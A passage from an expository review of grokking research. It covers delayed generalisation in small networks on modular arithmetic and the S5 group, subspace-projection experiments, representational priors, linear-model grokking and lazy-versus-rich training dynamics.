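Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, give a related account that doesn't use circuits or weight decay. They describe training as learning several "patterns", where a pattern is any mechanism that answers some of the questions correctly. In their account, the share of training examples that a pattern gets right follows an S-shaped curve over time, and the curve rises at different times for different patterns.

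They use three patterns. A heuristic is quick to learn and works on unseen questions, but it may apply to only a few of them. An overfitting pattern is nearly as quick to learn but works only on the training data. The third is slow to learn and generalises well, and training eventually favours it over the other two.

Modular division provides a real example of a heuristic. Networks learn early that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts test accuracy above chance. Memorisation then pushes accuracy on the other unseen questions below chance. Davies and colleagues think this happens because, for a given number, the held-out answers tend to be those missing from the training set, so a network that favours familiar answers tends to avoid them.

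In this model, as in the lookup-table simulation, learning the generalising pattern slowly is not enough to produce grokking. If the overfitting and generalising patterns both fit every training example and the network relied on them equally, test accuracy would stop at 50%. It reaches 100% only if training favours the generalising pattern, as efficiency makes it do in Varma and colleagues' account. But both models assume the different learning speeds, so their agreement does not explain where the speeds come from.

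Davies and colleagues also predicted that the same sequence should appear as networks get larger, not just as training gets longer. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss first fell a little, then rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training data, then fell again. They called this pattern model-wise grokking.

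### Timing memorisation and generalisation separately

It is almost circular to say that a network that grokked must have learned the generalising solution more slowly than the memorised one. When training accuracy is perfect but test accuracy is poor, the generalising solution must still be too weak to determine the answers. A real test has to measure the speed of learning each solution in a separate run. Song and Ye (2026) attempted this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* for small two-layer transformers on modular division.

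They defined generalisation time as the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% test accuracy on division. To measure memorisation time, they trained a network of the same size on equally many random questions with random answers, which have no rule to learn, and counted the epochs to 99% training accuracy. They repeated this for many network sizes and ten prime moduli between 97 and 139, usually with ten runs at each size.

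To grok, Song and Ye's networks had to memorise the training set quickly, and being large enough to store it was not sufficient. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so about 55,000 weights would be enough to store all the training answers for modulus 113. But networks well above that size still generalised with no delay.

Both times fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls faster. The formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their measurements give roughly these values for modulus 113:

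| Weights in the network | Epochs to memorise random answers | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 250,000 | 90 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |

The prediction is that grokking begins at the size where the two times are equal. Across the ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, so the prediction put the moduli in almost exactly the right order. The predicted sizes were too high, typically by about 48%. Even so, this predicted size was a better guide to the start of grokking than either the modulus or the storage estimate alone.

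Just below the predicted size, every run already had a delay, even though generalising on division took less time than memorising random answers. This is probably because random answers take longer to fit than the division training set, so the measurements do not establish that a delay can occur when the generalising solution is learned faster. Division has regularities such as the rule for zero, and a partly formed generalising circuit can help to fit the training questions. The result supports a competition between the speeds of memorising and generalising, but the time taken to memorise random answers is an imperfect measure of the time taken to memorise division.

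Song and Ye also set a low threshold for "grokking". They counted a network size as grokking if all ten runs had a delay of at least one epoch, which is about a dozen training steps. At several of the smaller widths they rechecked, the shortest delay was five epochs or less, whereas Jeong and colleagues measured delays of tens of thousands of steps on $S_5$. Song and Ye predict when memorisation starts to finish first, but they explain little about why some plateaus are so long.

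The way Song and Ye measured training accuracy may also hide some delays. They trained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. They measured training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with it off. When they turned it off for the random-answer runs, the measured memorisation times were two to fourteen times shorter, with the biggest change in narrow networks. Some of the small networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have memorised first.

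The ten-modulus comparison is not a fully independent forecast either, because generalisation time and the observed delay come from the same runs. A stronger test used larger moduli, which Song and Ye had left out when fitting their formulas. A larger modulus means more training examples, which slows memorisation. According to the formulas, memorisation should never be the faster process above a modulus of about 168, so no network size should grok consistently. The uncertainty range was wide, from 149 to 193. They found five exceptions at moduli 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199 among the sizes they tried. A delay still occurred in 30 of the 190 runs at modulus 199, so grokking was still possible there but unreliable.

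The method has less support outside the main training settings. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases. In those 19 cases, the crossing point did not detectably improve on a prediction from the modulus and weight decay alone. Results for network depth and starting weight size were too sparse to interpret.

The effect of network size on generalisation speed also seems to depend on the type of network. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tested 384 configurations of a simpler network without attention on modular arithmetic. Doubling the training data made generalisation about four times faster, but doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times faster. In Song and Ye's formula, doubling the width makes it more than four times faster. If Kataria's smaller effect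 is typical of simpler networks, widening them would lengthen the delay relative to memorisation, unless memorisation speeds up just as little.

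## What happens when the network is given the pattern early, or denied it?

To show that something inside the network determines when test accuracy rises, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether the delay changes. Measurements taken during the delay can show only that it changes before test accuracy does. Sivasankar first presented an internal signal as a cause of grokking, then withdrew the claim, partly because the experiment behind it had never manipulated the signal.

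If the delay is the time a network takes to learn the pattern, supplying the pattern at the start should remove the delay, and withholding it should prevent generalisation. Jeong and colleagues tested both predictions on $S_5$ and other groups. They needed to know before training what the pattern would look like inside a network, so they worked this out from group theory.

### Permutations and their blocks

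A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 96 form a group under addition modulo 97. The elements of $S_5$ are the 120 permutations (reorderings) of five objects, and combining two of them means carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If you swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, the object that began in position 1 ends in position 3. If you do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends in position 2.

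The multiplication table of a finite group lists the product of every pair of elements. For $S_5$ it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. Jeong and colleagues trained on a random 40% of them, which left 8,640 for testing.

The rotation method for modular addition has a counterpart for every finite group. Each element gets a matrix (a square grid of numbers) instead of an angle, and multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. This assignment of matrices to elements is called a representation. Every representation of a finite group splits into basic ones, the irreducible representations, which Jeong and colleagues call blocks. Blocks have the same role here as frequencies do in modular addition.

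$S_5$ has seven blocks. A block of $d \times d$ matrices describes each permutation with $d^2$ numbers.

| Matrix size | Number of blocks | Numbers per permutation, per block | Tells all 120 permutations apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 25 | Yes |
| 6 × 6 | 1 | 36 | Yes |

One of the 1 × 1 blocks assigns 1 to every permutation, so it carries no information. The other, the sign block, assigns 1 to the 60 even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, and −1 to the 60 odd ones. The signs multiply correctly, since two odd permutations combine into an even one, but the sign block can't distinguish one even permutation from another.

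The first 4 × 4 block is easier to picture as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if the permutation moves object $i$ to position $j$, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two such grids gives the grid for the combined permutation. Every row and column sums to 1, so only 16 of the 25 entries are independent. The second 4 × 4 block is the first multiplied by the permutation's sign.

Trained networks do use this kind of information. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks that had grokked $S_5$ and found neurons that track whether a particular object lands in a particular position. The 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify every permutation.

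### Computing the destination before training

Jeong and colleagues' main network has one hidden layer and a separate embedding table for each of its two inputs. One coordinate of an embedding, read across all 120 permutations, is a list of 120 numbers, or a point in a 120-dimensional space. Each block occupies its own part of that space, and a matrix called a projector removes everything outside that part. For the first 4 × 4 block, the projector's entry for permutations $x$ and $y$ is

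$$P_{xy} = \frac{f(x,y) - 1}{30}$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the number of objects that $x$ and $y$ move to the same position. Anyone can compute this without training a network.

A "right subspace" must contain a faithful set of blocks, meaning that the blocks together distinguish all the elements. It must also contain each of those blocks in full, because matrix multiplication uses every entry. When two permutations are composed, object 1 can reach position 5 through any of the five positions, so the network has to add five products. With only part of a block, the network might still distinguish all 120 permutations, but it would lack some of these products and could not reach the exact solution.

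The task's symmetry limits the candidate subspaces. Multiplying the first input on the left by a group element $g$ and the second on the right by $h$ changes the answer from $ab$ to $g(ab)h$, which only relabels the task. Jeong and colleagues prove that the only subspaces preserved by all such relabellings consist of whole blocks. For $S_5$, the smallest faithful choices are the two 4 × 4 blocks, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions.

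They call this destination "essentially unique", which fits $S_5$ better than modular addition. Modulo 113, each of the 56 frequencies alone is enough to distinguish all the numbers, so 56 minimal subspaces are tied. Nanda and colleagues' networks each used three to five frequencies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which blocks a network will use as an open problem, since the choice varies with the random starting point. The theorem also describes only the task, so it doesn't guarantee that training will end in one of these subspaces.

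### Supplying the subspace

Jeong and colleagues gave networks the right subspace by applying the projector to the embeddings at every training step, changing nothing else. The median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150, and the delay disappeared in all twenty runs. The unrestricted networks took up to 390 steps just to memorise the training set. The restricted networks still had to learn how to combine two embeddings into an answer, but did so very quickly.

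Several controls count against the possibility that the restriction helped only by making memorisation harder. Networks restricted to a random subspace of the same size never fitted the training set, and networks restricted to half a block never grokked. In another version, the experimenters applied the projector once, before training, and then left the embeddings free. Those networks could have drifted back to memorising, but they grokked within 240 to 270 steps.

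The delay also collapsed on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with one to twelve layers. Across five randomly chosen training sets, the median grokking step ranged from 73,000 to 85,000 for unrestricted networks and stayed at 150 for restricted ones. Seven published methods for speeding up grokking, where they worked, took ten to a thousand times as long as restricting networks to the right subspace. The comparison is unfair to those methods because the subspace is part of the answer, and Jeong and colleagues present it as a measuring instrument, not a practical training method.

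### Starting part of the way there

A network can also start with only some of its embedding in the right place. Jeong and colleagues define the alignment, $\alpha$, as the share of the embedding's total squared size that lies in the right subspace. A random embedding has an alignment of about 16/120, or 0.133. They rotated the initial embeddings to higher values without changing their overall size, then trained as usual. The grokking step $\tau$ followed the formula

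$$\tau = t_0 + C\alpha^{-p}$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial alignment and $t_0$, $C$ and $p$ are fitted constants. The exponent $p$ was 3.2. If we ignore the floor $t_0$, doubling the alignment shortens the wait by a factor of $2^{3.2}$, or about nine. Starting from the observed median for untouched networks, that gives:

| Initial alignment | Approximate grokking step |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 64,000 |
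| 0.20 | 17,500 |
| 0.27 | 7,000 |
| 0.40 | 1,900 |

As a control, they rotated the embeddings towards a random subspace of the same size, over the same range of alignments. This had no detectable effect on the grokking step, so the effect depends on which subspace the embedding is concentrated in.

The formula also passed a prediction test. It was one of five candidates that Jeong and colleagues had committed to before seeing the data. Fitted only to the rotated runs, it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the untouched runs, within 1.4% of the observed 64,050. The other four candidates were off by at least 29%.

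The exponent is less certain than this accuracy suggests. A second set of random seeds gave $p = 4.4$, which would mean a factor of 21 for each doubling of the alignment. Separate experiments that varied weight decay and gradient noise gave exponents of 2.4 to 2.6 in straight-line fits without a floor, or a factor of five to six. A head start consistently shortens the wait more than proportionally, but the ninefold figure comes from one set of runs.

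The reason for the power law is also unknown. It would follow if a head start compounds. Suppose alignment grows at a rate $k\alpha^{p+1}$ and the network groks soon after alignment reaches a threshold $\alpha_*$. The time to the threshold is then

$$\frac{\alpha_0^{-p} - \alpha_*^{-p}}{kp}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the starting value. With $p = 3.2$, about nine-tenths of the wait would pass before the alignment had even doubled from its chance level. But one of Jeong and colleagues' own results conflicts with such a simple picture. When they pushed the alignment of a partly trained network below chance, training undid the change within 1,400 steps and grokking came no later. If alignment alone set the pace, the network should have lost a great deal of time. The rest of the network evidently retains some of its progress.

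### Taking the subspace away

In the opposite experiment, Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings to blocks that don't distinguish all the elements. If only the two 1 × 1 blocks of $S_5$ remain, all even permutations have the same embedding, and so do all odd ones. When both inputs are even, the product is equally likely to be any of the 60 even permutations, so no guess can be right more than one time in 60. If the sign block is also removed, the limit falls to one in 120.

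Their accuracy-ceiling theorem generalises this argument. Let $K$ be the set of elements that the remaining blocks can't distinguish from the identity element, and let $|K|$ be its size. For multiplication, accuracy over the whole table can't exceed $1/|K|$. For other tasks, such as computing $a^{-1}b^{-1}ab$, the best strategy is still to give the most common answer among input pairs that look the same, and the ceiling is the share of all pairs for which that answer is right. The theorem applies to any network that receives only these embeddings, regardless of its depth or training time.

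Jeong and colleagues tested the theorem on 163 configurations, each a combination of a group, a task and a set of blocks. Accuracy levelled off an average of 3.0% from the predicted ceilings, which spanned three orders of magnitude. When they also restricted the output layer on $S_5$, each of the ten networks without a faithful block got 149 of the 8,640 test questions right. A rate of one in 60 would give 144, and the difference comes from which questions were in the test set. Six-layer transformers stopped at the same ceilings.

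These results show that the embeddings must contain a right subspace, but not that it must be the 16-dimensional one. Every block of $S_5$ larger than 1 × 1 takes a different value for each permutation, so the experiment had to remove the 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 blocks as well.

The ceiling is also not evidence that the network spends the delay searching for a solution. A network that receives the same input for 60 different permutations will fail whether training searches for a solution, slowly strengthens one, or uncovers one that was already there. The theorem would hold even if training finished in a single step. Jeong and colleagues accept this and base their claim about a search only on the timing experiments.

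### What untouched networks do during the delay

In the twenty untouched runs, the experimenters used the projector only to measure. They split the logits into a part with the group's structure and a remainder, which contained the memorised answers. At step 10,000, the sign block made up 96% of the structured part. So the network's structured output mostly separated even answers from odd ones, which could not bring accuracy above one in 60. The sign is probably easy to learn first because it takes only one number per permutation. Stander and colleagues found at least two neurons devoted to it in every network they trained.

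The 4 × 4 block that the network eventually used began to grow around the middle of the delay, later than in modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues saw the circuit start to form soon after memorisation. Once the 4 × 4 block overtook the sign block, the memorised part of the logits reached zero and test accuracy finished its sharp rise. The sign block hardly changed in absolute size while the 4 × 4 block grew past it, so these measurements don't show that the sign block was slowing the 4 × 4 block's growth.

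Without any help, the embeddings reached a median alignment of 0.545 at the grokking step and 0.905 by the end of training. Eight of the twenty runs never got above 0.58 but still generalised fully. Networks confined to an approximate version of the subspace grokked only if it matched the right one to between 0.85 and 0.93, because a confined network can never recover the directions it lacks. A free embedding with an alignment of 0.5, by contrast, can contain the entire right subspace along with a lot of other material.

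All twenty runs ended in the same one of the two tied 4 × 4 blocks, the one Stander and colleagues had found. Jeong and colleagues don't know why. In ten other runs, the initial embedding was given a small alignment (0.18) with the other block, and all ten ended there instead.

### Is the delay a search?

To test whether alignment affects the length of the delay or merely rises during it, Jeong and colleagues paused untouched runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings towards the right subspace and resumed training. The delay became shorter in all five runs, by a factor of 2.2 in the median run. Resuming without the rotation reproduced the original run exactly, so the rotation itself changed the timing.

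The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4. Jeong and colleagues take the stronger effect of the earlier rotation as a sign that the network is searching, but a later rotation also has less waiting left to shorten. If a run would have grokked at step 64,000 and the factors apply to the whole wait, the early rotation brings grokking forward to about step 29,000, which cuts the remaining wait from 59,000 steps to 24,000. The later one brings it forward to about step 46,000, which cuts the remaining wait from 34,000 steps to 16,000. Both remove more than half of the remaining wait, so the comparison is weak evidence of a search.

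The results also fit a steady movement towards a known destination better than a "search" that tries one place after another. In this form of slow growth, progress speeds up as the network gets closer. Consistent with this, gradient noise, which a random search would need, hardly affects the delay. Weight decay had a much larger effect on how long the movement took.

A slow approach to the right subspace doesn't always produce grokking. Jeong and colleagues usually trained with the AdamW optimiser. The plateau disappeared when they used small batches, and also when they replaced AdamW with SGD with momentum, a simpler optimiser that averages recent gradients. Reaching the subspace still took up most of the time before generalisation, and supplying it made generalisation come 74 times sooner with small-batch AdamW and 22 times sooner with SGD. Training still led to the same subspace, and small-batch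 AdamW stopped at the same ceilings when the experimenters took that subspace away.

All of this comes from one new preprint about group tasks in which each element has its own embedding. If an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first, the projector works no better than one onto a random subspace of the same size. For tasks without algebraic structure, the right subspace isn't defined.

### Borrowing structure from another network

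Other researchers had already shortened the delay by supplying structure, though they usually had to obtain it from a trained network. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first compared fixed ways of representing the numbers in addition modulo 113. The network grokked when each number had its own symbol, and also when the numbers were represented by embeddings from an OpenAI text model, which contain general knowledge about numbers. When the numbers were given as the sines and cosines that the rotation method needs, the network memorised and generalised at the same time. Binary digits also removed the sharp transition for addition, but not for multiplication. The network benefits from information that suits the task, and general information about numbers isn't enough.

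When nobody knows the right representation for a task, Xu and colleagues train a small network first and use its embeddings to start a larger one. The small network doesn't have to solve the task. In one case, they took its embeddings when it had reached only 30% test accuracy, and an eight-layer transformer that started from them generalised with little delay. Including the small network's training, this took about a fifth of the computing time needed to train the transformer from scratch. In a simpler classification task, a three-neuron network can't exceed 75% accuracy, but Xu and colleagues prove that a large network using its features can generalise almost perfectly after one training step.

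The small network must still find some of the pattern. When Xu and colleagues took embeddings from different points in its training, the large network generalised well and quickly only with those from after the small network had grokked. The method moves the wait to the small network, which takes less compute to train. It also supports the view that a partly correct embedding can be very useful before the network that contains it gives many correct answers.

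In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network until it grokked, kept only the connections with the largest weights, and reset those weights to their original random values, so only the choice of connections carried over from training. The reduced network then learned the training and test questions at nearly the same time. Shrinking a full network's initial weights to the same total size didn't reproduce the effect, and neither did deleting the same number of connections by standard methods that don't use a trained network. The choice of connections therefore matters, as the choice of directions does in Jeong and colleagues' placebo test.

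Maps from before about epoch 25,000, when the original network had not fully generalised, did not lead to full generalisation. This is better evidence about when the generalising circuit becomes dominant than about when it forms, because the maps contain only the largest weights and would leave out a circuit that was present but still weaker than the memorising one.

Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had memorised its training set, kept its weights fixed and used training to select which connections to delete. Test accuracy rose to 92% on average. Selecting deletions is itself a form of learning, so this doesn't prove that the memorising network already contained a working circuit. Earlier work they cite found subnetworks that perform well even inside random, untrained networks.

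### Encouraging the right groupings

A third way to supply structure is to reward the network for developing it. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a term to the loss for addition modulo 97. The term pulls together the network's internal representations of questions in the same group and pushes the others apart. Howe compared three groupings: by correct answer, which uses only labels the network already receives; by the difference $a - b$, which needs the same periodic features; and at random. Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), added two more.

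| Questions that the extra term pulls together | Runs that grokked within 50,000 epochs | Typical effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times faster at the strongest setting, slower at the others |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | No speed-up |
| Same two numbers in the opposite order | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |
| Both numbers in the same bands of ten | 1 of 15 | – |
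| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |

Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network needs to form the right representation. The table shows only that a harmful pressure can block the solution, since groupings that conflict with periodic features nearly always prevent grokking within the time limit. It doesn't show that forming the solution takes up the normal delay. Even the correct grouping kept some runs from grokking that would otherwise have done so. Howe attributes this to a side effect of the extra term, which makes the weights two to three times larger.

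The companion paper also corrects the first one on speed. When Howe held the total weight size at its best value, ordinary training generalised as quickly as training with the correct grouping. A network can therefore skip most of the delay without any information about the pattern. The grouping mainly made training less sensitive to weight size. Raising the weight size modestly above its best value slowed grokking by a factor of about 31 in ordinary training, but only 1.22 with the grouping.

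Howe's timing experiment resembles Jeong and colleagues' rotations at steps 5,000 and 30,000. Grokking was 2.7 times faster when Howe applied the correct grouping only during the first 2,000 epochs, and 2.1 times faster when he applied it only during the next 2,000. For a run that normally takes 20,000 epochs to grok, that means grokking at about epochs 7,400 and 9,500. Supplying the structure 2,000 epochs later thus delayed grokking by about 2,000 epochs, which is what we would expect if the help were equally useful at either time. Howe instead interprets the difference as a real advantage of early structure.

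## Can a network grok without discovering anything new late in training?

The networks in those experiments have to build a representation of the symbols before they can generalise, but a linear model uses its inputs directly as features. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so training can only change how much each input counts. Yet Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found that such a model can reach high test accuracy long after it reaches high training accuracy.

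### A linear model that groks

Levi and colleagues use a "teacher" with fixed random weights to supply the right answers, and train a "student" that starts from different random weights to imitate it. Each input is a list of 1,000 random numbers. Training minimizes the squared error, with no weight decay. Because the answers are numbers and not categories, they count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

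When a training set has 1,111 examples with 1,000 inputs each, some weighted sums of the inputs stay close to zero across the whole set by chance. If the student gives such a sum the wrong weight, the mistake hardly changes its answers on the training set, so training does little to correct it. On new examples these sums aren't unusually close to zero, so the mistake affects the student's answers as much as any other.

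Let $e_i$ be the student's error in direction $i$, and let $\nu_i$ be the average square of the inputs in that direction over the training set. Over new examples this average is 1 in every direction. The two losses are therefore

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i \nu_i e_i^2, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \sum_i e_i^2$$

Training follows the gradient of the first sum, so with learning rate $\eta$ each error shrinks at a speed set by its own $\nu_i$:

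$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-2\eta\nu_i t}$$

Errors with the smallest $\nu_i$ last longest. The training loss multiplies them by this small $\nu_i$, but the test loss includes them at full weight, so it falls later than the training loss.

Random-matrix theory predicts how widely the $\nu_i$ spread. With 0.9 inputs per training example, they range from about 0.0026 to 3.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, the squared error halves every five steps in the fastest direction and every 6,600 steps in the slowest. With a starting loss of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, Levi and colleagues' formulas give approximately these values:

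| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0086 | 100% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to a quarter of $\epsilon$. That happens at about step 2,400 for the training set and step 22,900 for new examples, a delay of 20,500 steps. If we set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 instead, the same run passes 95% at about steps 130 and 2,100. The delay is then about a tenth as long, even though the weights are the same at every step.

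Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how one defines accuracy and does not mark a change from memorising to understanding. They are right about the accuracy threshold, since nothing special happens in training when the loss crosses it. But the gap between the training and test losses is real. At step 2,400 the test loss is 87 times the training loss, so changing the threshold can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

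During the delay, the student learns the teacher's weights in the neglected directions. It learns them in the same way as the other weights, only more slowly, and no new feature appears. There is also no competing solution to mask this slow growth. Test accuracy climbs steadily from 17% to 95% over 20,500 steps, whereas in modular addition it stays flat for a long time and then jumps.

The training data must also determine the answer. With more inputs than examples, some directions are missing from the training set, and the student never learns them. At 1.5 inputs per example, a third of the initial test loss never goes away. Levi and colleagues found that their formulas also describe small networks with one hidden layer, including one with non-linear neurons, but they call this evidence preliminary.

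### Grokking outside neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced a delay in linear regression by a different method. They trained a model on two points to classify numbers, giving it each number along with three misleading extra inputs, such as the number's square. The initial weight was 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and had nearly caught up by epoch 2,000. Training only shifted weight from the misleading inputs to the useful one.

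Miller and colleagues' model did not grok without weight decay, but Levi and colleagues' did. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Miller and colleagues' two examples cannot determine four weights, so the training loss can be equally low whether the model relies on the misleading inputs or the useful one, and only a penalty on large weights can determine which it uses. Levi and colleagues used more examples than inputs, which is enough for the training loss alone to determine the weights.

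Miller and colleagues also saw delays in Gaussian processes, models that predict the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs. Training adjusts how similarity falls with the distance between inputs. A Gaussian process has no layers in which a circuit could form, so grokking in general cannot require circuits. When Miller and colleagues removed the penalty on complex solutions in their classification experiments, the delay again disappeared.

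They propose a general mechanism from these cases. If a complex solution that fits the data is easy to reach and a simple one is hard to reach, the model finds the complex one first, and the penalty then slowly pulls it towards the simple one. Adding random bits to the inputs creates many new ways to memorise without creating any new way to generalise. In line with this mechanism, adding 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six small arithmetic tasks lengthened the delay roughly exponentially in a network with one hidden layer.

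Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their linear-regression result needed hand-picked starting weights, and that their measure of complexity for Gaussian-process classification is hard to compare between two points in training. Their experiments are good evidence that grokking can happen outside neural networks, but weaker evidence for the mechanism they propose.

### Delays made by large starting weights

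In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues made networks grok ordinary tasks by starting training with larger weights. Networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, normally improve on new images as they fit the training images. When Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting weights by a constant, the network fitted the training images quickly but improved on new ones much later. A network trained on film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the training set within 100 steps but only began to generalise at around step 1,000. For a network trained on molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000.

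Reducing the starting weights and holding their total size constant throughout training also removed the delay on addition modulo 113, so that training and test accuracy rose almost together. The network still had to learn how to add, so discovering a solution does not have to come after memorisation.

Liu and colleagues think the representation matters less for MNIST digits than for addition. When they gradually replaced the MNIST images with an artificial version that revealed the answer, neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much, so the raw images are already close to a good representation. For addition, the representation determines whether the network guesses or reaches perfect accuracy. On this view, the late change on MNIST is mainly that the weights shrink, while on addition a new representation also has to form. But they made the MNIST comparison with all 60,000 images,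 and the network that grokked had only 1,000, so it may still have lacked useful features.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the effect of large starting weights by the speed at which a network learns features. In lazy training, the weights move so little that a linear approximation around their starting values $w_0$ describes the network well:

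$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

In lazy training, the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ acts as a fixed list of features of the input $x$, and training only adjusts their weighting. In rich training, the features also change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily, with unsuitable starting features, and learns better ones later.

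Large starting weights can make training lazy, and so can multiplying the network's output by a large constant. If the constant is 100, the weights have to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the data, so the features barely change. To test whether the size of the weights matters in itself, Kumar and colleagues started with Liu and colleagues' large weights on MNIST and lowered only the output constant. The delay disappeared. Lowering the constant also removed the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition.

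These interventions speed up the learning of all features at once, so they cannot identify which feature a network needed to learn before it could generalise. To identify that feature, Kumar and colleagues built a simpler task. The right answer is half the square of one weighted sum of the inputs, and each neuron outputs a mixture of a linear and a quadratic term. The starting features favour linear functions, although the answer has no linear part. At first the network fits its training data with a linear function, and its test loss rises. Between about epochs 1,000 and 2,000, the neurons' weights begin to align with that weighted sum, and the test loss falls.

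In this case the network does learn a new feature late. At the start, its quadratic part treats all directions alike, so it doesn't single out the right one. The experiment used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the total size of the weights grew. The same was true of a small network that grokked addition modulo 23. Shrinking weights therefore cannot be the general cause of grokking.

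In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the same random inputs but changed the labels, which they ranked by how easily the network's starting features could express them. The network generalised at once with the easiest labels, grokked with the 70th-easiest, and never generalised with the 100th. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) likewise treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen starting point, which one can avoid by making the starting weights small relative to the answers.

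Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this account in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. An "implicit bias" is training's tendency to favour some solutions that fit the data over others. According to Miller and colleagues, the proof covers idealised networks with small weight decay and shows a sharp change from lazy to rich training. With large starting weights, training first favours the solution that fixed features would give, and later favours either the solution with the smallest weights or the one that separates right from wrong answers most widely. The proof concerns which solution training favours, so whether the later solution contains a new feature depends on the task.

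### Other routes without weight decay

If nothing shrinks the weights, something else has to move the network away from memorisation. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) proposed that an instability in adaptive optimisers does this. These optimisers, such as Adam, adjust the size of each weight's updates to its recent gradients. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe the 2022 finding as sudden gains in generalisation that coincide with periods of unstable training and rapidly growing weights.

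Grokking doesn't require an optimiser instability, although one may help some networks to leave a memorising solution. Both Kumar and colleagues and Levi and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent, which has no adaptive step sizes. Nanda and colleagues used an adaptive optimiser, and many of their networks still grokked without slingshots.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the other 96 by 25. The other 96 terms in the formula then add up to about a billionth of the correct answer's term. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so the computer rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and training no longer raises the correct logit.

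This is called softmax collapse, and a network without weight decay can run into it after memorising because nothing keeps its logits small. The network might then never generalise, so some failures to grok without weight decay may come from limited numerical precision rather than the difficulty of the pattern. Rounding does not explain the delay in general, however, since the linear students above have no softmax. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) also describes a solvable model that groks without slingshots, regularisation or limited precision.

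Lyle and colleagues instead changed the speed of learning. Their account centers on the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. As the weights grow, the same update changes the network less. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 117 and rescaled the weights to their original size during training, so that only the learning rate could alter this ratio. They report that raising the learning rate could cause grokking at any point in training, and that the rates that did so also made the internal features change faster. This fits late feature learning better than the explanation that the weights only have to shrink.

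### A feature that is there from the start

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, distinguish learning the right feature from generalising. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals $\varepsilon y$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01, so it is weak but determines the label perfectly. The other inputs, which they call nuisance features, are random numbers of ordinary size, unrelated to the label.

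The network's output is

$$f(x) = \theta y + z\cdot w$$

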